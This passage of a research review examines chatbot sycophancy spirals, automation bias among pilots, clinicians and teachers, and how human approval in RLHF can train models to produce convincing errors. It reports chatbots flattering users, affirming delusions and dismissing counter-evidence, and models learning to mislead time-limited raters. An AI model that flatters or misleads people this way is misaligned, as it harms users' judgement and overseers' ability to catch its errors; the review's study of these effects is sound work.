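These figures are not reliable forecasts. Chandra and colleagues cite a rough estimate that $\pi$ is between 50% and 70% for leading AI systems, which would imply that about a third of naive users spiral. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users by February 2026. Even if the 300 documented cases are a small fraction of the real number, the model greatly overestimates how often users spiral in ordinary use. It does establish that a spiral requires neither bad reasoning nor false statements.

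### Users who expect flattery

The naive user reasons perfectly, but from a false belief about the bot. A critic could say that a truly rational listener would allow for flattery. If the user knew that the bot flattered half the time and could invent facts, she would multiply her odds by only 1.14 when it agreed with her, instead of 1.5. When it disagreed, she would still divide them by the full 1.5, because only an impartial reply could contradict her.

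In practice she doesn't know $\pi$, so Chandra and colleagues modelled an "informed" user who starts without knowing how often the bot flatters and learns this as she goes. This is difficult because a bot might keep agreeing either to flatter her or because she is right. Spirals were much rarer than for naive users, but still significantly more common than with the impartial bot when $\pi$ was between 0.1 and 0.5. Above 0.5, they became rarer because heavy flattery was easy to spot, so the user ignored the bot and stayed undecided.

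Informed users were more vulnerable to the bot limited to true facts than to the one that could invent them. Chandra and colleagues suspect that this is because selective use of true facts is harder to detect. Stopping a chatbot from making things up, but not from flattering, could therefore leave its most sceptical users slightly worse off.

The damage is limited, though, for a listener whose assumptions about the bot are correct on average, because she will be right about 99% of the time when she is 99% sure. If she starts undecided, she can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most one conversation in 99, averaged over the kinds of bot she considered possible. The rate with an impartial bot is already up to 0.8%, so flattery can't add much. Chandra and colleagues reply that a very slight increase still matters when a billion people use chatbots. Real users may also fall well short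 of this ideal. Torres and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, both eventually suspected that their chatbots were flattering them but kept spiralling.

Chandra and colleagues compare the informed user to the judge in a well-known economics result, Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's "Bayesian persuasion" (2011). In it, a speaker influences a rational listener, here the judge, by choosing what information to produce. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) explains that the speaker commits to that choice in advance.

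Suppose that 20 of 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. With no further evidence, she convicts nobody. The prosecutor designs an investigation that incriminates all 20 guilty defendants and also 20 of the 80 innocent ones. He tells her exactly how it works and reports every result truthfully. An incriminated defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, so she convicts all 40. A thorough investigation would have led her to convict only the 20 guilty defendants.

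The judge makes as many mistakes as if she had heard nothing, convicting 20 innocent people instead of freeing 20 guilty ones. The investigation produced no false reports, yet the prosecutor got twice as many convictions as the facts justify. An overseer is in a similar position when an AI system decides which tests to run on its own work. She can know that every reported result is accurate, and even how the system chose the tests, and still be no better at catching its errors.

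The comparison with flattery isn't exact, because the prosecutor always wants a conviction while a flatterer will support either side. The judge also knows the prosecutor's method with certainty, and a user who has to guess at the flatterer's method can do worse than the judge.

### Evidence from outside the conversation

In both models, the user gets information only from the chatbot. Suppose the naive user also reads impartial facts elsewhere, 60% of which point to the truth and 40% to the falsehood. On average, each fact moves her toward the truth by a fifth of the amount that one message can. If she is nearly certain of the falsehood and the bot always flatters her and invents facts, each reply moves her the full amount toward the falsehood, so she needs more than five outside facts per reply to recover. If the bot can only choose among true facts, about three outside facts for every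 two replies are enough.

Strong evidence works much faster. A single observation that is 130 times more probable if her belief is false than if it is true will undo a lead of 12 messages. One competent mathematician who finds the error may be enough to correct someone who wrongly thinks he has made a mathematical discovery.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, reach a similar conclusion using equations from physics. They multiply how strongly the chatbot echoes the user, $a_e$, by how much the user likes flattery, $a_f$. In the simplest case, belief can lock into one of two extremes once

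$$a_e a_f > 2r$$

where $r$ is the rate at which the user would change her mind unaided. Strong genuine evidence can still pull her out, but a chatbot that picks its sources to suit her is harder to counter. Because the two factors multiply, a user who doesn't care for flattery can break the loop even if the chatbot never changes. The researchers didn't fit the equations to data from people, so they can't say how strong the evidence would have to be.

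Other people can also supply the evidence. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026), by the same researchers, simulates a social network in which everyone talks to a chatbot and to each other. In the simulation, a few well-connected, well-informed people can bring the whole group out of a false belief. But the model assumes that these people move steadily toward the truth and ignore everyone around them, which comes close to assuming the result.

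A spiral therefore need not trap people who get good outside evidence and accept it. But *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) warns that some users come to trust the chatbot over external sources, or to feel that mainstream knowledge is irrelevant. In the chat logs, some chatbots also dismissed counter-evidence that users brought to them.

### More facts, different questions and changing bots

Chandra and colleagues gave the bot two facts per round for convenience. Restricting the bot to true facts protects the user much less when it has more facts to choose from. The chance of finding at least one true fact that supports the falsehood is 64% with two facts, 92% with five and over 99% with ten. A chatbot that selects which facts to present would therefore rarely need to lie about a subject with a large literature.

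The user can also change which facts the chatbot selects. In the model, she removes the feedback by asking the factual bot for the case on each side equally often. With two facts per round, she then sees facts pointing to the truth 60% of the time, exactly as she would from an impartial bot. With ten, the mix is close to 50:50 whatever the truth is, so she learns almost nothing from counting the facts, but she isn't misled either.

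The models also assume that the bot's tendency to flatter stays constant. Ghosh and colleagues describe a model by Gallacher in which the bot flatters more when the user is satisfied, which makes spirals develop faster. Real chatbots can also change during a conversation. In small tests with simulated users, Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, found that chatbots told to be honest pushed back at first but returned to affirming the user's delusion within a few turns. They could criticise the same claims correctly outside the conversation. A user who checks for flattery early on may therefore get a misleadingly good result.

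### One conversation or a hundred

A spiral also takes many messages. Three validating messages bring an undecided naive user to only 77% confidence, and five to 88%. Someone who starts 95% sure of the truth must receive 19 more messages pointing to the falsehood than to the truth to become 99% confident in the falsehood. She will also mostly state the truth, so a flattering bot will mostly support it. Batista and Griffiths' central result applies even to short conversations, because examples drawn from the user's own guess fail to improve the average belief from the first one onward.

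The strongest evidence against applying these models to everyday advice comes from Conlon and Schwardmann. They had 1,500 people make decisions in 30 kinds of task, including investing, forecasting and dividing money with a stranger. Participants said which way they leaned, then either chatted with an AI system or didn't, and then decided. The AI was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, chatting with it reduced the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations, and improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the gap to widen.

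The two models assume that every supporting message is new evidence. But people who lean toward a view probably already know the main arguments for it, so they may learn more from a few opposing arguments than from many supporting ones. Conlon and Schwardmann's AI still supplied opposing arguments, whereas the chatbots that confirmed people's guesses about the rule behind 2-4-6 gave them nothing that conflicted with those guesses.

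When Conlon and Schwardmann made the AI more sycophantic, the benefit shrank, as the models would predict, but participants still didn't become more polarised than people who had no chat. Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, so users who keep coming back for more flattery seem less typical. However, each participant had only one conversation about each decision, while Torres talked to his chatbot for weeks.

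## Automation bias and apparent authority

A machine can mislead an overseer without arguing or flattering, as happened with the pharmacist who filled a prescription because the safety software raised no alert. Psychologists first studied such mistakes in aircraft cockpits, long before people used chatbots, and later researchers took most of their terms from that work.

### Errors of commission and omission

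In a 1992 flight-simulator study, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues presented pilots with an engine fire and an automated checklist that wrongly advised shutting down the engine that wasn't burning. Three-quarters of the pilots complied, although other cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist, according to Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* One-quarter of the pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

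Following a machine's wrong advice is an error of commission. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning, as when a pilot misses a drift in altitude that the altimeter shows but the autopilot doesn't flag. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found both kinds of error among students monitoring a simulated flight. Students with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse than students with no aid, partly because they missed events that the aid failed to announce.

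Similar errors happen in medicine. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's false diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In a tenth of cases, this led to drugs the patient didn't need.

Complacency is the related habit of monitoring a machine less closely than one should. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) treat complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of too much trust in the machine. They conclude that automation bias tends to be stronger when a machine recommends a specific action than when it only helps with analysis.

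A mistake made with a machine's help counts as automation bias only if the person had access to contrary evidence and enough time to use it. Jovchevski and colleagues therefore exclude errors that result from an unreasonable workload. If a manager gives a reviewer ten seconds per case, for example, the errors the reviewer misses are mostly the manager's fault.

### Two ways to ignore contrary evidence

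Jovchevski and colleagues also distinguish weak automation bias from strong. An overseer shows weak bias when she follows the machine without looking at contrary evidence she could easily have consulted, and strong bias when she has seen the evidence and follows the machine anyway. The pharmacist who never opened the patient's file showed weak bias. If the pharmacist had read about the allergy and decided that the software must be right, that would have been strong bias. During the Iraq War in 2003, US Patriot missile crews followed their system's threat classification despite noticing that some of its displays were wrong, and fired on two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

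Weak bias seems to come mostly from saving effort, and strong bias from trust. In early work by Skitka and colleagues, people who believed that computers make better decisions were much more likely to follow a computer that contradicted information in plain view. When the information was harder to find, attention and effort mattered more than this belief. Putting the allergy on the pharmacist's main screen would therefore help a pharmacist who doesn't look for it, but not one who sees it and still defers to the computer.

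Deferring to a machine can be reasonable even when one has seen evidence against its advice. A doctor has good reason to doubt her own reading when it conflicts with software that is right far more often than she is. Whether she defers too much depends on how often the software is right in cases like the one in front of her.

Most experiments record only the final decision, so they can't show which kind of bias affected it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one such experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very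 experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. All of them could see the image, but some may have stopped examining it closely once they saw the suggestion.

### A chatbot secretly made right or wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured deference to a chatbot in three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants answered seven questions that each had a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents, but it costs 5.

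Participants with access to the chatbot, GPT-4o, could consult it as much or as little as they liked. The researchers used hidden instructions to make it give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, chosen at random, with a short explanation each time.

In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without the chatbot answered 45.8% of questions correctly. Those with access to it answered 71.0% correctly when it was right, about 25 points higher, and 31.5% when it was wrong, about 14 points lower. These averages include the many questions on which people never opened the chatbot, so the effect on those who consulted it was probably larger.

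Access to the chatbot raised people's confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%. If the chatbot was right half the time, their accuracy rose by only about 5 points on average, roughly half as much as their confidence. People who had received more wrong answers weren't significantly less confident.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI system's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They contrast it with using a calculator, where the person hands over one step and stays in charge of the rest. The table shows how often people who consulted the chatbot followed it, and the likelihood ratio these rates imply.

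| Experiment and condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no time limit or reward | 92.7% | 79.8% | 1.16 |
| 2: no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 1.08 |
| 2: 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% | 0.93 |
| 3: no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 1.10 |
| 3: reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.60 |

In all but the last condition, people were about as likely to follow the chatbot when it was wrong as when it was right. The ratio below 1 under time pressure could be due to chance.

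The word "surrender" is a little strong for these results. Many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answers unaided, so some participants who seemed to defer may have had their own guess confirmed. Others couldn't solve the question and had no reason to suspect sabotage, so it was sensible for them to take the answer of a system that normally does well on such questions. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring can be rational, and repeat the point in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026).

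People who trusted AI more were much more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, people who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow them.

### Time pressure, rewards and feedback

People answering alone got 46.9% of questions right with unlimited time and 32.6% with a 30-second limit. Under the limit, people who consulted the chatbot on two or more questions got 71.3% right when it was correct, but only 12.1% when it was wrong. A rushed overseer therefore has more to gain from a good system, but is less able to work out the right answer when it fails.

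In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents per correct answer, plus a chance to win $20, and told them after each question whether they had been right. This more than doubled the rate at which they rejected wrong advice, from 20.0% to 42.3%. Shaw and Nave introduced the payment and the feedback together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

The improvement looks less impressive next to what the same people could do alone.

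| Condition | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

People given rewards and feedback did much better in every column, but a wrong chatbot still left them about 19 points below their unaided level, compared with 12 points for the other group. The difference between these losses may be chance, because the unaided figures come from one question per person. Still, the results suggest that rewards and feedback made people better at the questions without protecting them from the chatbot's errors. People given rewards and feedback gained nothing from the chatbot when its right and wrong answers were averaged together.

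### Doctors trained to question AI

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered evaluating its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o alongside the usual references. Half of the doctors got GPT-4o's normal recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

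NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the AI recommendations. Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. Scores averaged 84.9% with normal advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, and the difference after statistical adjustment was 14 points. The flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, so if the entire drop occurred in those cases, scores on them fell by about 28 points.

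The trial can't show that the training failed, because it included no untrained doctors. It also had no group working without AI, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from bad advice on three cases with the loss of the good advice that the other group received. In the first experiment by Shaw and Nave, participants scored 39.5 points lower with wrong answers than with right ones, but only about 14 points lower than with no chatbot. If the proportions were similar for the doctors, most of the difference between their groups would come from the good advice they missed. Even so, a doctor who had caught all three errors and worked out the right diagnosis each time would have lost no points.

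### What the label "AI" adds

A machine's advice can influence people because of its content or because it comes from a machine. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, isolated the effect of the source by changing only who had supposedly given the advice. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a pupil's exercise already marked 5 out of 10, supposedly by either a colleague or an AI grader. A list stated which of the pupil's five answers were right. A 5 was too harsh for four right answers, where the fair mark was 8, and too lenient for one, where it was 2. The teachers then gave their own mark.

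When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the harsh one, and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had, a difference of about 14%. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the effect of the AI label at 0.30 points, or 22%.

The label had no detectable effect when the mark was too lenient. Teachers were off by 1.93 points when the mark was labelled as a colleague's and 1.81 when it was labelled as an AI's. But the adjusted difference could plausibly range from 0.63 points in the AI's disfavour to 0.41 in its favour, so the study doesn't rule out that teachers also defer to lenient AI marks.

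In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou said that when AI is strict, "people read that as competence". This would explain the difference between harsh and lenient marks, but the evidence is mixed. In the statistical analysis, perceived ability accounted for most of the label's effect on harsh marks. But the teachers rated the AI grader as less able than the colleague in both cases, though the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. They also gave these ratings after choosing their own mark, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

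The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The differences between these groups and other teachers were less certain, but they don't support the idea that people who know technology well make better overseers.

The initial mark was a larger problem for the teachers than the AI label. The mark was three points off, and whoever had given it, they typically corrected only about half of the error, even after reading a list that practically gave them the answer. The AI label made this common human weakness somewhat worse.

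### Fluent explanations

An AI system can also seem authoritative because it explains itself well. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to decide whether skin marks were harmless moles or melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without AI help, and the AI was right about ten of them. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and confidence level. Some also saw a heat map of the relevant parts of the image, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from a language model.

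| Help from the AI | Change when AI was right (points) | Change when AI was wrong (points) | Overall change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations seem to have worked by making people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. If these effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, adding a written explanation would lead to more correct judgments than a prediction alone as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. But this threshold assumes that a missed melanoma is no worse than a false alarm, and most of the improvement with AI help came from recognising harmless moles.

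The AI's explanations rarely described features that weren't there. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and its explanation cited the mole's uneven shape, which was real. People without training were also more willing to accept vague or generic explanations, as Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*.

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors and concluded that the doctors resisted the AI's errors. Xu suggests in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that experts check an explanation against what they know, while a novice may treat it as part of the evidence. This is plausible, but the doctors' results only weakly support it. Their task was much harder because they had to name a skin disease from a photograph, and their first answer without AI was right only 11.5% of the time, so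 wrong advice could hardly make them less accurate. The 320 medical students who did the same task are a better comparison, and they seemed more likely to defer to the AI.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

Half the participants in each group gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. The others saw the AI's answer first, then reconsidered with it hidden. Xu and colleagues report that seeing the answer first made people more deferential. They counted someone as deferential if the person misdiagnosed every image that the AI misdiagnosed. The share of deferential people rose by an average of 8.4 percentage points among laypeople, which could be chance, and by 19 points among doctors who saw written explanations.

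With 153 doctors divided among eight conditions, 19 points is only about four people. The measure is also crude, because it counts people who would have been wrong anyway. Even without AI, a doctor who is right 11.5% of the time would miss two images in a row about 78% of the time. This also helps explain why the study found that the most deferential people were the least accurate on their own.

The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy in either group. This doesn't rule out an effect on deference, because following the AI more often would have helped on most images, where it was right, and hurt on the few where it was wrong. But the case for having people decide first, a popular remedy, needs better evidence than this.

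### Experts who give AI too little weight

Other experiments find experts making the opposite mistake and giving AI advice too little weight. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions. The system was more accurate than 78% of them, judged against the combined opinion of five senior specialists, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their average accuracy. Their estimates moved toward the AI's, but by less than its accuracy justified.

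Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. A simple equation shows how it differs from automation bias. Suppose a radiologist combines her own view with the AI's prediction as follows:

$$\log(\text{final odds})=a\,\log(\text{own odds})+b\,\log(\text{AI's likelihood ratio})$$

Bayes' rule requires $a=b=1$, provided that the likelihood ratio includes only what the AI adds to her own reading. Automation bias means giving the AI too much weight relative to her own view ($b>a$), and automation neglect means giving it too little ($b<a$).

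The radiologists also treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, though both were based on the same X-ray. Suppose a shadow on the image leaves a radiologist at even odds that the patient has pneumonia. The AI flags the same shadow, and such a flag is four times as common in patients with pneumonia as in others. If the AI has noticed nothing else, its flag is no new evidence and she should stay at 50%. If she treats it as independent evidence, she will move to odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. If she also gives it only half weight ($b=0.5$), she will move to 2 to 1, or 67%, which is still too high even though she has underweighted the AI.

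This explains why the AI's predictions could make some decisions worse. They improved decisions when the AI was very confident or the radiologist was unsure, and worsened them when the AI was unsure or the radiologist was confident. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own assessments properly, either the radiologist or the AI should decide most cases alone.

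People who check facts show a similar pattern. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online experiment in which people responded too little to an AI's predictions about whether claims were true, but also made less effort when the AI was confident. The researchers told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy in an interview that people's overconfidence explained most of the problem. In terms of the equation, people erred more by setting $a$ too high than by setting $b$ too low. Showing people how often they are wrong might therefore help more than telling them how accurate the AI is.

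### The cost of overruling a better adviser

An overseer who responds to warnings about over-reliance by rejecting advice whenever she has doubts may make more mistakes if the adviser is better than she is. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in the journal *Science* in which its AI system MAI-DxO and generalist doctors worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), the AI reached the right diagnosis in 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors with reference materials did so in 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

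If a doctor with the same accuracy replaced the AI's diagnosis with her own in one hard case in ten, choosing those cases no better than at random, she would lose 47 correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients.

She would do better to overrule the AI only when she disagreed with it, but her disagreement is weak evidence that it is wrong. If their mistakes were independent, the AI alone would be right in 53% of hard cases (0.83 × 0.64) and the doctor alone in 6% (0.36 × 0.17). When they disagreed and one of them was right, the AI would be the right one almost nine times out of ten. Its advantage would be even greater if they tended to get the same cases wrong. To justify overruling it, she would need evidence that favoured her diagnosis by about nine to one, such as a test result that the AI hadn't seen.

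The comparison doesn't settle how useful doctors would be as overseers, because they were making their own diagnoses, not reviewing the AI's. Recognising a mistake can be much easier than finding the answer. But the evidence on whether doctors add much to a good system is discouraging. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which access to a language model didn't significantly improve doctors' reasoning, although the model scored higher on its own. Medical Economics describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies which found that teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone.

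### When each error is likely

Overseers are most likely to over-rely on AI advice when they have no answer of their own and can't easily check the machine's. Laypeople judging moles and students facing trick questions were in this position. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior doctors and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when the output is harder to check.

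People are more likely to rely too little on AI advice when they have already formed a confident opinion, as experts usually have. According to Medical Economics, about three-quarters of studies on the topic find algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate, and this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. People can also become reluctant to use a machine after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still makes fewer mistakes than they do.

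Expertise protects against some errors better than others. The most experienced radiologists in the mammogram study resisted wrong suggestions best but still misread more than half of those images. But in a 1998 study that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones, perhaps because experts can question a bad recommendation but have nothing to question when a machine gives no warning. Years of safe flying may also have taught the pilots that there is usually no problem when there is no warning.

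Experimental design matters too. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave a definite answer with reasons, while Agarwal's radiologists saw a set of probabilities and had to work out what to do with them. This difference in design may explain the surrender in one study and neglect in the other as much as differences between the participants do. That explanation fits Parasuraman and Manzey's observation that specific recommendations produce more bias, and today's chatbots mostly give them.

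### Why average trust is the wrong measure

Two groups can rely on an AI system equally often and differ greatly in how well they do it, so a moderate level of trust doesn't ensure good reliance. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people without a time limit followed the chatbot about 77% of the time, averaging over its right and wrong answers. In the third, those with rewards and feedback followed it about 75% of the time, but they were better at choosing when to follow it, with a likelihood ratio of 1.60, compared with 1.08 for the first group. A campaign to raise or lower trust would change how often people follow a system without necessarily making them any better at choosing when. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, a review of three decades of research, similarly makes appropriate reliance the goal, not maximum trust.

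People's stated trust in AI can also be a poor guide to their behaviour. On a scale from −5 to 5, the Greek teachers averaged 0.03 on whether AI can grade fairly and −1.03 on their willingness to let it grade. Despite this apparent scepticism, the AI label made them less likely to correct a harsh mark.

Averages can also hide who bears the errors. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found no sign that people followed an algorithm's prediction more than the same prediction from a human expert. But the 904 participants in the second experiment followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers call this selective adherence, and didn't find it among the 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment,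 which took place shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the childcare benefits system. They suspect the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

Suppose an AI system sends a benefits office fraud warnings that are equally accurate for two groups of claimants, but officials act on 80% of the warnings about one group and 40% of those about the other. If the system flags 100 honest people in each group, officials will accuse 80 in one group and 40 in the other. If there are equal numbers of warnings about each group, officials act on 60% overall, which looks like healthy scepticism but hides the difference between the groups.

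## What happens when people's approval trains and tests the AI

An overseer who accepts a wrong answer lets one mistake through. If a developer then uses her approval in RLHF, that mistake can shape the answers other people get. Developers also use people's ratings to decide which version of a model to release.

### The argument, premise by premise

The worry is that training can make answers more convincing faster than it makes them more correct. People sometimes approve answers that are wrong but convincing, and training makes a model give more of whatever people approve.

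*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. $R^*$ is true correctness. $R^{\text{human}}$ is the approval of a person with limited time. $R^{\text{train}}$ is the score from an automatic stand-in for that person, usually a reward model, because asking people about every answer would cost too much. Training optimizes only $R^{\text{train}}$. If the stand-in has a quirk that people don't share, the model being trained may exploit it, but people will notice the odd results and reject them. The dangerous case is a stand-in that shares people's weaknesses, because $R^{\text{human}}$ then rises with $R^{\text{train}}$ while $R^*$ stays the same.

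Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of the training, in which

$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{answer})\propto P_{\text{old}}(\text{answer})\times e^{\beta r}$$

Here $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is how hard the developers optimise. Suppose a model's answers are right 50% of the time, wrong but convincing 10% of the time and obviously wrong 40% of the time. People approve the first two kinds and reject the third. In the table, $\beta$ is 1, right answers get a reward of 2 and obvious errors get 0. Convincing errors get either 2 or 2.5. At 2.5, raters choose them over right answers 62% of the time.

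| | Before training | After, if convincing errors get 2 | After, if they get 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50% | 76% | 70% |
| Convincing but wrong | 10% | 15% | 23% |
| Obviously wrong | 40% | 8% | 8% |
| False approval rate | 20% | 65% | 75% |
| Approved answers that are right | 83% | 83% | 75% |

Training makes the model more accurate in both cases, but the false approval rate more than triples. This happens even when raters have no preference for convincing errors, because training removes the obvious errors and leaves the others. In the last column, an approved answer is also less likely to be right than before training.

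Shapira and colleagues prove that training increases agreement with a user's false belief only if, among the model's original answers, agreeing ones tend to earn more reward. To see how often this happens, they took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Agreement earned more on average for about 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies increased sycophancy on the questions where agreement earned more, and reduced it on the others. Training on people's approval can therefore increase sycophancy, but on most of these questions, favoring higher-scoring replies made the model more likely to correct the user.

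### What raters reward

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the first detailed evidence about the ratings. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published set of human ratings, and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness. Matching the user's views was among the features that best predicted which answer people preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the chance of preference by more than about 6 percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

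Sharma and colleagues then tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the agreeing reply, because the bare correction gave no explanation and the researchers had picked the agreeing reply from 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained the mistake, the model usually scored it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers who didn't hold the misconceptions also preferred good corrections overall, though less reliably on the harder ones.

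The effects of training were mixed. Two forms of sycophancy grew while Anthropic trained Claude 2 by reinforcement learning. But the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so human ratings can't be the only cause of its sycophancy.

A larger analysis weakens the simple claim that people reward flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to compare answers in three sets of ratings. Unlike earlier researchers, they recorded whether the user's claim was valid. The last column of the table covers only invalid claims about morality or relationships. It gives the percentage of times raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus the percentage of times they preferred the less agreeable one.

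| Ratings | Who gave them | Preferred the more agreeable answer | Preferred the less agreeable | Gap on invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 |

In the remaining pairs, the two answers were equally agreeable. The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. But the Chatbot Arena raters, unlike the Community Alignment annotators, clearly favoured agreement with bad moral claims.

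That contrast fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues. They expect more sycophancy when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, because someone with a misconception will tend to reward a reply that shares it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who rates the answers, since the three sets also differ in their questions, instructions and models.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

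On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. On Sunday the company changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

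OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". This is OpenAI's own early diagnosis, and it published no experiment that removed only the thumbs data, so how much the user ratings contributed is unknown.

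Testing also failed to stop the sycophantic update. Before release, OpenAI gave it to a small number of users and compared their thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage with those for the existing model. The users seemed to like the update. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests that could have held up the release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the good results from users.

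The trial with users could hardly have caught the fault, because it relied partly on the same thumbs ratings that had helped train the model, and a model that has learned to earn a thumbs-up will do well in a test that counts them. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release on qualitative evidence even when user metrics are good.

### Paid raters and users

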